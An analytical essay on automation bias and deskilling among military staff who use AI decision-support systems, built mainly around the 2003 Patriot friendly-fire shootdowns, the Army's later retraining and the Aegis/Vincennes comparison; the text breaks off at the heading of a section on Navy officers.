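# Training and technical expertise as remedies for over-reliance on AI in military and security staff

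## Over-reliance on AI, loss of skill, and three proposed remedies

Armed forces and security agencies increasingly give their staff AI decision-support systems. This software analyses data and offers a finding, a prediction or a recommendation to a person, who formally makes the decision. Militaries use it to identify targets, sort intelligence, route forces and allocate supplies. Israeli forces have used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and machine learning to identify targets. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), senior commanders received in minutes information that used to take hours or days.

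The person who decides is supposed to be the safeguard against the software's mistakes. That safeguard weakens if staff come to accept wrong advice or lose the skill needed to recognize it. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, partly to reduce the risk of over-reliance. Two other proposed remedies are to build a corps of highly trained specialists and to place technical experts inside operational units.

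### One analyst and one wrong output

Suppose an analyst in a headquarters is watching drone imagery. The software draws a box around a lorry, labels it a mobile missile launcher and recommends it as a target. In fact the lorry carries a crane. A picture from the previous week, two clicks away, shows the same lorry lifting roof beams at a farm.

If the analyst forwards the recommendation without opening the older picture, she makes a commission error, which means acting on wrong advice from the system. If the software then draws no box around a real launcher under trees in the next frame and she moves on, she makes an omission error by failing to act because the system raised no alert.

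Both errors may stem from automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability warrants. An analyst who relies on a very good system will sometimes repeat its mistakes, so a mistake alone does not prove bias. She shows bias when she has contrary evidence available and gives the software's label more weight than its reliability justifies. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on healthcare, notes that most research finds better overall performance with decision support, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces.

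The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that should have been followed. Our analyst might discover the mistake about the crane and the next day dismiss a correct warning about a real launcher. The standard military example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 and killed nearly 300 people. Its AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of aversion. An earlier policy brief, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), more cautiously states that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The record of an accident under extreme stress may not show whether the crew rejected the correct reading or failed to take it in.

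A training programme should aim for calibrated reliance, which means following the system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. A course that only made the analyst suspicious would reduce her commission errors, but it could also make her reject good advice.

### Not checking and not being able to check

The analyst may have forwarded the crane as a target for either of two reasons. She may be able to tell a crane from a launcher but not have looked. Or she may have looked, and even opened the older picture, but been unable to tell the difference because she has relied on the software to do it for three years.

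*Automation*, a report to NASA by Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, provides clear evidence that people fail to check automated aids. In one experiment, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told the aided group that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. These students still missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, against 0.18 in the group without an aid, and they followed 3.92 of six wrong directives. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81 per cent when it was 94 per cent. Simulated flight tasks in a laboratory are very different from work in a targeting cell, and the aided group did better across all 100 events. But the result raises doubts about any course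 that consists mainly of telling people that AI makes mistakes, because these participants knew the aid could fail and had the correct answer on the same screen.

Workload is part of the explanation. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, people grow complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. But Lyell and Coiera (2017), who screened 890 papers and kept 40 for *Automation bias and verification complexity*, found automation bias even in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis in which verifying the machine's answer took a lot of mental work. They proposed reducing that load as a remedy. Their evidence is incomplete because few of the 40 studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group. Still, an analyst who must open four databases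 to test one label faces the kind of task they describe.

Over-reliance persists with modern language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a state-of-the-art model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses even when the model was wrong.

Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided because a machine usually does it. It is harder to demonstrate from accidents. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009 after ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and did not recognise the stall. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report a concern that aircraft which protect pilots from their own errors had eroded the pilots' flying skills. They also blame the flight management system, which gave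 so many warnings at once that the crew could hardly work out what was happening. The crash is consistent with deskilling, but the effect of lost skill cannot be separated from that of the warnings.

A headquarters can tell the two explanations apart with an unaided test, in which the operator works with the system switched off. If the analyst recognises the crane from the raw pictures, her skill is intact and the problem is how she checks the system's output. She may need more time per target, fewer simultaneous tasks, or practice at catching bad outputs. If she cannot recognise it, these measures will not help. She needs practice reading imagery, which a course on machine learning will not provide.

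### Supervising a machine is a different job

Many of these systems move staff into supervisory control, where the machine runs the task and the person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this is a different job from the old one, and in some respects a harder one. She wrote about industrial process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

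She began with studies of vigilance, which had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a written log does not solve the problem either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

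An operator who controls a process by hand also keeps track of its present state and what it will probably do next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this knowledge. Someone who has only been monitoring and must suddenly take over has to act on minimal information. An analyst who receives a finished target recommendation is in a similar position. She did not follow the lorry through the week, so she has no expectations to check the label against.

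Skills also decay without use. Bainbridge pointed out that people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. People retain little of the theory they learn in a classroom without practical exercises. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. An organisation can therefore lose skills even if no individual forgets anything, because experienced staff retire and their replacements never learned those skills.

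Asking an operator to check a computer's decisions is also a problem in principle, because engineers install the computer to decide better or faster than she does. She cannot repeat its calculation in real time. She can at most judge whether the result is acceptable, and she needs grounds independent of the computer to do so.

Bainbridge recommended that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, if that wasn't possible, practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted instructors to teach general strategies for solving problems instead of fixed responses. She also advised against artificially raising the computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. That warning is directly relevant to seeded errors, which are wrong outputs that an instructor inserts in an exercise or test to see whether the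 operator catches them.

Some parts of her argument apply better than others to AI in a headquarters. Her points about memory, attention and keeping an up-to-date picture of the situation apply to any kind of diagnosis, but reading imagery has no close counterpart to the fine control of timing and gain needed to keep a chemical process steady.

### Why a more accurate system can make the problem worse

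More accurate software produces fewer wrong outputs, but it also makes checking less rewarding. Suppose a check takes the analyst five minutes. She finds a mistake for every 50 minutes of checking if the system errs once in ten outputs, but needs more than 80 hours to find one if it errs once in a thousand. At the lower error rate, each check is almost certain to confirm the output, and a busy person will reasonably start to skip it. She also sees too few errors to learn what they look like.

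Experiments support the same conclusion. Kahn and colleagues quote Lyell and Coiera's report that studies consistently found significantly more automation-bias errors with aids of constantly high accuracy than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. This comparison of steady with varying accuracy does not show that people make more such errors with every good aid than with every poor one. Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely, which is plausible but goes a step beyond the comparison. They also call the bias primarily an issue of human factors and training, but that does not follow from the comparison, because the conditions differed in how the machine behaved.

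Missing a higher share of an AI system's errors causes more harm only if the total number missed also rises. In an invented example, a system is wrong in 20 of every 1,000 outputs, and an analyst who is used to its mistakes misses a fifth of them, so four wrong outputs get through. An improved version is wrong in only 10 of 1,000, but she now misses three fifths, so six get through and the upgrade does more harm. If the upgrade had cut errors to one in 1,000, at most one could have got through even if she checked nothing. Greater accuracy makes the overall outcome worse only when the share of errors missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

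A machine-learning system can lose accuracy when conditions change, sometimes without any sign that it has. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how this can happen in medicine. A usually reliable system meets a kind of case absent from its training data and makes a confident but wrong prediction, and a busy clinician stops considering alternatives. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) lists such shifts of context among the main limits of military decision support, along with skewed data that can result from enemy deception. This kind of failure is more likely in military work because conditions change and an adversary has every reason to make them unfamiliar. For example, an analyst may trust a system because of last month's record when the enemy has changed its camouflage this week.

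Bainbridge argued that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. An organisation that cuts training because its new software works well is therefore making a mistake.

### Three remedies and what each assumes

Retraining is meant to change how operators respond to wrong outputs, by teaching them how the system fails or having them practise the underlying task. One course may teach AI literacy, which means understanding how AI systems work and fail well enough to use and question them sensibly. Another may have analysts practise reading imagery without software. For operators involved in lethal operations, CSET recommends examinations and formal qualifications, with recurring certification of the units that use the systems. The effects of all these measures must carry over from the classroom to a night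 shift under pressure, when operators have less time and a stronger motive to accept the system's answer.

A specialist career path gives operators experts to consult. An armed force selects people, trains them in depth and gives them a career in which they keep using the skill. In theory, most operators need not understand the system thoroughly if the institution has enough people who do. The weakness is that our analyst consults a specialist only if she suspects that something is wrong, and an analyst with automation bias does not suspect it. Specialists can still help her indirectly, by testing systems before they reach her or by writing better instructions.

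An embedded specialist is a technical expert who works inside an operational unit alongside the people who use the system. The specialist can notice, without being asked, that the software has begun to mislabel cranes, then warn the watch and report the failures to the developers. Working this closely with the unit may also make the specialist less independent, particularly if their own standing depends on the system's success. And if the analysts leave all the questioning to the specialist, they will be relying on a colleague instead of the software, and that colleague will not always be available.

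CSET's proposal for a Responsible AI Officer in military units is close to this third remedy. The officer would pass on new information, promote AI literacy and report incidents to higher authority, much as existing safety programmes handle mishaps. These duties seem more like a safety officer's than an engineer's, so a unit could fill the post without gaining anyone who can diagnose a faulty model.

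Specialists and embedded experts can compensate for an operator's lack of skill, but they do not restore the operator's skill. If a unit must work when the network is down or the expert is absent, somebody on watch still needs to be able to do the task.

### The rivals to training

The analyst might also have caught the error if the software had shown last week's image beside its recommendation, or if a standing order had forbidden her to forward any target based on a single image. Neither change would require her to know more. In a 2024 CSET brief, Kahn and colleagues provide a framework for comparing such options, which divides the causes of automation bias and the places to intervene into three levels.

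| Level | What shapes reliance | The brief's case | Example of a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Experience, knowledge, confidence in oneself and in the system | Tesla drivers | Qualification standards |
| Technical design | Interface, feedback and alerts | Airbus and Boeing aircraft | A consistent design philosophy |
| Organisation | Doctrine, procedures, training policy | The Patriot and AEGIS missile defence systems | Regular review of rules of use |

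The first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, is an example of over-reliance at the user level. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored repeated alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. When Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023, it sent a software update with more prominent warnings but provided no training or certification. Training seems to be the obvious missing remedy in that case.

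Aviation is less encouraging, because even highly trained airline pilots have failed to overcome poor design. Airbus sets limits that pilots cannot exceed, whereas Boeing traditionally lets pilots override the automation, and both approaches have a good safety record when the maker applies them consistently. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain the change well to pilots. Two crashes within five months of each other killed 346 people. Investigators found that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed in its hazard analysis. An army that updates its targeting software every few weeks runs a comparable risk, because its operators trained on an earlier version.

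Rules of use are an organisational measure. CSET suggests that commanders specify the time, place and context in which staff may use a decision-support system, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions change. Such a rule could stop the analyst from using the tool in conditions where it tends to fail, but the analyst would also lose its help there.

The levels overlap. Training acts on the user, but an organisation writes the syllabus and also decides on career paths and embedded posts. The framework also leaves out workload, time pressure and stress, which the brief acknowledges as influences but places beyond its scope. Lyell and Coiera put weight on mental load, so this is a serious omission for anyone choosing between remedies. If the analyst skips checks because she has 40 seconds per target, a rule that gives her five minutes may help her more than better training.

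The organisational case is the most useful of the three for a military reader because AEGIS and Patriot are such similar technologies. Both offer similar modes of operation, up to launching defensive missiles without human input. The US Navy built its procedures for AEGIS around decisions by several qualified sailors, while the US Army's procedures for Patriot favoured the system's own decisions. Disasters happened under both arrangements. The Vincennes was an AEGIS ship, and in 2003 Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft and killed three people.

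## Patriot crews: the 2003 shootdowns and the retraining that followed

Patriot is a US Army system of radars, control stations and launchers that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot units successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine of their 11 engagements. In the other two, they shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Army asked a team that included John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to explain what had caused the two shootdowns and how to prevent more. The team's recommendations included better training, and it spent years afterward tracking how the Army responded.

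### How Patriot came to fire without an order

In each Patriot battery, an officer and an assistant fight the air battle from a van. The radar detects an object and the software classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if a person authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it, which puts the crew in supervisory control.

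In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that an engineer at the prime contractor told him the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-ballistic-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, in a more cluttered sky where mistaken identity is more likely. Its automatic mode is also close to all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence an engagement.

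When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units in its guidance not to use automatic mode. The 1991 Gulf War changed this. A ballistic missile leaves too little time for people to control each step of an engagement, and Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scuds, although critics later disputed how many it had hit. Despite anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, the Army came home complacent, according to Hawley. It used less experienced crews and gave them less training. By 2002, CSET notes, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

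In a 1992 working paper, Hawley had applied research like Bainbridge's to air defence, but he failed to persuade the system and training developers he approached.

### Two shootdowns with different causes

In the first shootdown, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire at in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide, according to *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's programme for fitting systems to the people who use them. CSET reports that in some of the 2003 friendly-fire incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. It does not say which incidents, but the F/A-18 engagement was automatic, so the description probably fits the Tornado. If so, the crew made a commission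 error with almost no time to look for contrary evidence.

The F/A-18 case was stranger. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any missile was fired. They left the system in automatic mode and had units put their launchers on standby, so the system could select a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

Electromagnetic interference between radars then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer at the battalion's control post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor uses its own seeker as it approaches a target. Since there was no ballistic missile,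 it found the F/A-18 nearby and destroyed it.

The tactical director's mistake was what human-factors researchers call a failure of mode awareness. He was trying to keep the option to fire open, and he either did not know or did not remember what the system would do once the launchers were ready. Automation bias is a poor description of this mistake, since he had not accepted a recommendation to fire. A course that taught him to doubt the software's classifications might not have helped him, because he needed to know that under the new standby procedure, making the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire.

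Hawley's 2007 report gives a simpler account, in which the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The fuller 2017 account has different implications for training. If the crew fired at a false track that matched no real object, skill at recognising such tracks might have saved the pilot, while better skill at telling aircraft from missiles would have done little for him.

An Army board of inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight bias and thinks both crews did what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

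The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded to the second shootdown by barring them from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each engagement. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. US units launched no more Patriots in that campaign and, luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. The order changed the rules for using Patriot rather than the crews' training. It worked at once, but it would have left forces dangerously exposed to attack if Iraq had kept firing.

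In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*.

Two of the 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, and this figure of 18 per cent prompted the Army's inquiry. It covers only engagements, so it leaves out the friendly aircraft that crews correctly did not fire on. With only 11 engagements, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 per cent, so the figure is a weak baseline for judging whether later training worked.

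### Why the crews trusted the system

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, home of the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He worried that operators did not take in what their displays showed and trusted the automation absolutely. His request led to the Patriot Vigilance project. Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and observing crews in training and operations.

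The team's causal model starts years before the war, when designers practiced what Hawley calls undisciplined automation. They automated functions and expected operators to handle whatever the system could not. They paid little attention to what those leftover tasks were, whether people could reasonably perform them, how to train people for them, or how they affected the reliability of crew and equipment together.

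The model's next element is the Army's handling of known faults. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and operator training, tactics and operating procedures did not include information about it. Users continued to believe that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles, so even a conscientious operator had little reason to check its classifications.

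Training made matters worse because crews prepared for air battles much as they prepared to pack up and move the battery, by mastering a routine. Evaluations also measured how well crews performed the routine, so those who did well believed they were ready for combat. The Army's board of inquiry criticised this emphasis on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Personnel practices also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts in both the battery's van and the battalion's control post.

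Finally, the air defence branch's apparent success in 1991 had fostered a culture that encouraged crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. This led to automation bias in 2003, but Hawley warns against placing much of the blame on the operators. Concept developers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made the decisions that produced it.

This account is plausible, but it does not measure how much each cause contributed, which anyone choosing between new software and new training would want to know. The team built the model as a broad explanation and deliberately did not analyze the operators' actions step by step. Hawley had also held similar views since 1992, so he came to the case with a theory already in mind. The Army's own board made the same criticism of the training, which supports that part of the model.

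The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, also examined Patriot's performance. SpaceNews reports that the Board's summary listed three causes: excessive autonomy, poorly performing combat identification systems, and an inability to combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors. Crew training cannot supply the missing data. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the Board as finding that the problem was "not exactly a surprise" and being puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly.

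### What the investigators recommended

The team reported to General Vane in October 2004 with two recommendations. The first was to re-examine the automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command so that people could supervise the system effectively. Soldiers, rather than the software, were to make the final decision on whether to fire. The second was to develop more effective crews and command teams by reconsidering how much expertise the job required.

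A month later, the Defense Science Board recommended much the same. It wanted Patriot to move towards having operators understand and control each engagement. It also called for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

Patriot's managers then asked for more detail. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) sets out what the second recommendation would involve. It distinguishes routine expertise, which is competence when things work as they should, from adaptive expertise, which is the ability to cope when they do not. An operator with routine expertise can run the standard drill for a ballistic missile, while one with adaptive expertise can also notice that a track does not behave like a ballistic missile and work out what to do. Adaptive expertise depends on routine expertise,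 so the paper does not propose abandoning the basics.

Adding the 2003 incidents to the syllabus is not enough, because they are examples of a wider class of anomalies and later battles will produce different ones. If crews rehearse the same surprise repeatedly, it becomes another drill. Instructors have to vary the surprises and teach crews to expect that the system will sometimes be wrong, without making them distrust it entirely.

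Part of the syllabus would teach crews where the system's automation becomes unreliable and why, and expose them to those conditions. Developers would first have to identify the conditions and their causes through testing. Crews could then trust the system in some situations and scrutinise it in others. Hawley and colleagues doubted whether even well-prepared operators could do this reliably and called for experiments. Laboratory studies that expose trainees to an aid's faults are directly relevant to this question.

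### How much practice, and how to test it

The 2006 report takes its estimates of the practice needed from general research on expertise, not from data on Patriot crews, so they are at best a guide to scale. In one source, the minimum for a novice to become an entry-level expert is 5,000 hours, or two years of full-time effort. At 40 hours a week without a holiday, that would take about two years and five months. In another, the transition to expert takes 10,000 hours.

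Hawley and colleagues compared the US Army's training times with those for Israeli Patriot crews and for American air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports. The Army figures are estimates from conversations with experts.

| Job | Time to qualify | How people qualify |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot control officer | About 8 months | About four months of Patriot instruction, then as little as four months on the job |
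| US Patriot control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months on the job |
| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months | Several courses with periods of unit service between them |
| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then a two- to three-year apprenticeship |

Eight months of 40-hour weeks would provide only about 1,400 hours, even if trainees spent every hour practising air battles. Israeli operators also sit periodic hands-on examinations after they qualify, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically. Air traffic controllers must repeat on-the-job training when they move to another centre, although experienced ones may progress faster.

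The comparison shows that other organisations consider such jobs worth much more preparation, but it includes no error rates for Israeli and American crews, so it is not evidence that the extra time prevents errors. Hawley and colleagues say that neither benchmark is necessarily right.

They also insist that time on the equipment is not enough. They want deliberate practice, in which an expert watches the trainee, corrects her and has her repeat what she did badly. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, in which crews worked through a scenario without close supervision. Feedback has to explain why a decision was good or bad, since a trainee can make the right choice for the wrong reason. Scenarios also become less useful after about three uses with the same group, because trainees recognise them and start to give the answer they think is expected.

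They recommend assessing crews on the whole job, using benchmark scenarios of known difficulty with stated objectives, and having the school and the units apply the same standard. The usual Army method breaks a job into tasks and sets a standard for each, so a trainee could pass every task in sequence and still have no idea how to fight an air battle. A benchmark scenario that included a misclassified aircraft would resemble a test with seeded errors, because the crew could pass only by noticing the misclassification.

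An unaided test has a narrower use for Patriot crews than for imagery analysts, because people cannot manually carry out every step of a ballistic-missile engagement in time. An examiner could still test whether an operator can identify a track from its height, speed and course without seeing the software's label.

The Army moved people to new jobs before they could become experts. Hawley and colleagues argued that Patriot operators needed professional development comparable to that in Army aviation, where warrant officers can spend a career flying while commissioned officers move on to staff work and command. Retraining would therefore have required something like a specialist career path to work as intended.

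### The follow-up test

The Army's main technical response was a new software package, Post-Deployment Build 6, which addressed many of the faults that the war had exposed. The Army also tried out a fire coordination centre in the battalion command post. Hawley compares the centre to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser. It was meant to give the people who decide on engagements a better picture of the situation than two soldiers in a van could have.

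Hawley's team monitored a test unit that trained with the new software from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed its scheduled training events, but individuals and crews did not meet their performance objectives. Many of the weaknesses identified in the 2006 report reappeared. The training gave too little attention to air battles, its standards and methods were inadequate, and crews received poor feedback.

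Hawley writes that friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent" in the test. These conditions included lost tracks, wrongly matched tracks and broken network connections. Hawley gives no count, and the unit's poor preparation makes the result hard to interpret, because the failures could have come from the software, the crews or both. The organisers also rewrote some test events to work around the crews' shortcomings.

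The test shows that new software, a new command arrangement and a completed training schedule were not enough to prevent the old mistakes. It is not evidence that adaptive training fails, because the unit did not receive it. Completing training is not the same as reaching a standard, which matters for any force that reports its progress by counting people who have taken a course.

The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new software version demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided. Yet the request for permission to release it mostly left out the human problems. Hawley found an institutional reason why such findings had little effect. If a test reveals a hardware fault, the programme manager must produce a plan to correct it, and an independent evaluator tracks the plan. The evaluator judged that it had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands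 responsible for training and could only tell them about the problem.

### What the Army changed

The Army did make some changes, several of which Hawley described in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). One was a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. It replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby, and it directly addresses the kind of confusion that destroyed the F/A-18. Crews still needed training. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that design changes altered how crews used the system and so gave them new things to learn.

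The team also worked with the Air Defense School to demonstrate the training it had recommended. Expert operators taught members of an operational Patriot unit, using separate training equipment, prototype lessons and deliberate practice. Hawley says the training performed well and was well received, but the article gives no scores or comparison group. The demonstration is the closest this case comes to a trial of the remedy, but too little information is public to estimate its effect.

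Afterwards, units could acquire the additional training equipment, but the Army left the teaching much as it was. There was little follow-up on deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part. Heavy staff turnover, due partly to two continuing wars and partly to the normal working of the personnel system, added to the problem. Staff at an advanced training facility said that crews often needed extensive remedial lessons before they could use the facility.

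By 2017, Hawley reported, the Army had also accepted that Patriot was not always right and had added oversight to firing decisions. Training included incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learned how to query the system to check its classifications. But training was not substantially longer. Most changes were additions to old courses, and operators still moved on before becoming truly proficient. Incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

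### Why Hawley became less optimistic

Hawley's pessimism comes partly from this record. For more than a decade, he saw the Army adopt only some of the changes he thought it should make, mainly those that fitted its existing courses and career system. On this reading, retraining remains a promising remedy that the Army never fully applied.

But by 2017 he also doubted that the remedy could fully work. He wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. Like Bainbridge, he pointed out that it is hard to stay vigilant and to take over suddenly, and he added that simulators cannot easily prepare people for the extreme cases in which they are most needed. He concluded that it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

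These reasons call for different policies. If poor implementation is the problem, the Army should lengthen training, change how it teaches and keep people in post. If the limit is human attention, those measures will only partly help, and the Army should restrict what the system may do or redesign the points where a person intervenes. Hawley's case history is good evidence of poor implementation. His claim about human limits relies on the wider research and his own experience, because nobody has tested Patriot crews who had completed the full programme.

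There is some evidence that organisations can sustain high reliability in complex and unpredictable conditions. Hawley cites air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft-carrier decks, where crews and controllers study near misses closely and stay wary of success. He does not count Patriot units among these organisations, and notes that several of them had to create distinct cultures that put them at odds with their parent services.

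He does not oppose automation. He thinks people who intervene too much could be overwhelmed by a large salvo of ballistic missiles. In his view, prudent use means that crews learn from experience when to trust the system and build expertise on hard cases, while developers revise the design as they learn how people use it.

### Six skills and seven proposals

*Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), a study sponsored by the US Army Research Institute, examined what to teach Patriot crews. The researchers interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators and identified six key skills: crew resource management (coordinating people, information and equipment), decision-making, interpretation, situational awareness, system operation and vigilance.

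The soldiers also ranked eight problems by the damage each could do to a mission, on a scale where 8 was worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, averaging 6.9. Automation bias ranked second lowest, averaging 3.0. Most soldiers said that Army training had stressed the consequences of automation bias so heavily that they would not simply give in to the system.

That could mean the post-2003 training worked, or it could reflect overconfidence. The ranking records opinions and does not measure how often crews accept wrong classifications. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still made errors by following it. The warrant officers, Patriot's technical specialists, worried more about automation bias than other soldiers, but the groups were too small for a meaningful statistical comparison.

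The interviews also suggest that bias can come from ignorance as well as uncritical deference. An operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the system's picture of the sky cannot tell when to question that picture. Soldiers said they gained much of this knowledge by studying on their own, often during deployments.

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven interventions:

1. Develop standard measures of supervisory skill. Evaluations usually record outcomes, such as whether the crew destroyed the missile and avoided friendly fire. Evaluators would also score observable behaviour that reveals the underlying skills, so that a crew that succeeded by luck would still learn what it had done badly.

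2. Teach operators why the system does something, as well as which settings to change. The lessons would cover its limitations and the operator's own part in guarding against automation bias.

3. Help operators form a mental model of command and control early in training. This is an internal picture of how the system, the crew and the higher headquarters fit together. It would help an operator see, for instance, that another post may hold information that she lacks.

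4. Teach the "third and fourth order effects" of actions, a phrase that came from the soldiers. Teams would work through scenarios away from the equipment and discuss what might follow from a decision beyond its immediate result. The order to bring the launchers to ready in 2003 is the kind of action that such an exercise could examine.

5. Train crews in coordination before they begin air-battle exercises. Crews often work out who does what by trial and error. Established principles of crew resource management could give them better methods and perhaps shorten the time to certification.

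6. Use crew training to build situational awareness explicitly. Instructors would specify which data and messages contribute to an accurate picture, where they come from and how a crew shares them.

7. Cross-train people in one another's roles before they deploy. Operators inevitably have to cover a colleague's tasks at times, and those who do not understand the other role can become overloaded or lean on the system.

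These proposals come from interviews, observation and earlier research, and the study did not test any of them. Several repeat advice from 2006, including the recommendations on mental models, crew coordination and better assessment. This is consistent with Hawley's complaint that the Army had not acted on that advice.

The list also leaves General Vane's original question largely unanswered. Vigilance is one of the six skills, but none of the seven interventions trains it directly. Drzymala and colleagues explain that vigilance is hard to practise at home because crews seldom monitor for long periods until they deploy, when they typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours. If fatigue and boredom are the main obstacles, shorter shifts might help more than extra training. The proposals also do not address how long operators stay in their jobs.

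### Aegis and the opposite mistake

The Navy put more weight on human judgement in operating its Aegis system than the Army did with Patriot. The two systems have largely the same functions, according to CSET's side-by-side list, but the Army drilled its crews for speed, whereas the Navy relied on several qualified sailors.

Aegis and Patriot differ in equipment as well as in training and doctrine, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of training and doctrine. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic functions for querying aircraft, assigning identities and removing clutter, individually or together. Patriot has a single automatic identification mode, and Hawley's main complaint about its automatic engagement is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. Aegis's finer controls may have made it easier for sailors to stay involved.

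The Navy's approach did not prevent disaster either. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that the ship's software had correctly identified, because they either overrode the identification or never took it in. In the Tornado shootdown, by contrast, the software misidentified the aircraft.

The two cases show why how often a crew overrules its system is a poor measure of its training. If all mistakes are equally serious, overruling the system helps only when the crew is right more often than the system in the cases where they disagree. Training could therefore make crews much more willing to intervene and still lead to worse decisions.

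After the Vincennes incident, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how to train Aegis crews. According to Hawley and colleagues, it concluded that training must develop adaptive decision-making and address team as well as individual performance. The Patriot investigators recommended the same two things for crews with the opposite problem. This makes sense because crews in both services had to interpret ambiguous tracks under pressure, and someone who can do that well has better grounds for accepting or rejecting the system's answer. Hawley and colleagues give no figures on whether Aegis crews trained this way made fewer mistakes.

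## Navy officers: keeping skills that automation displaces

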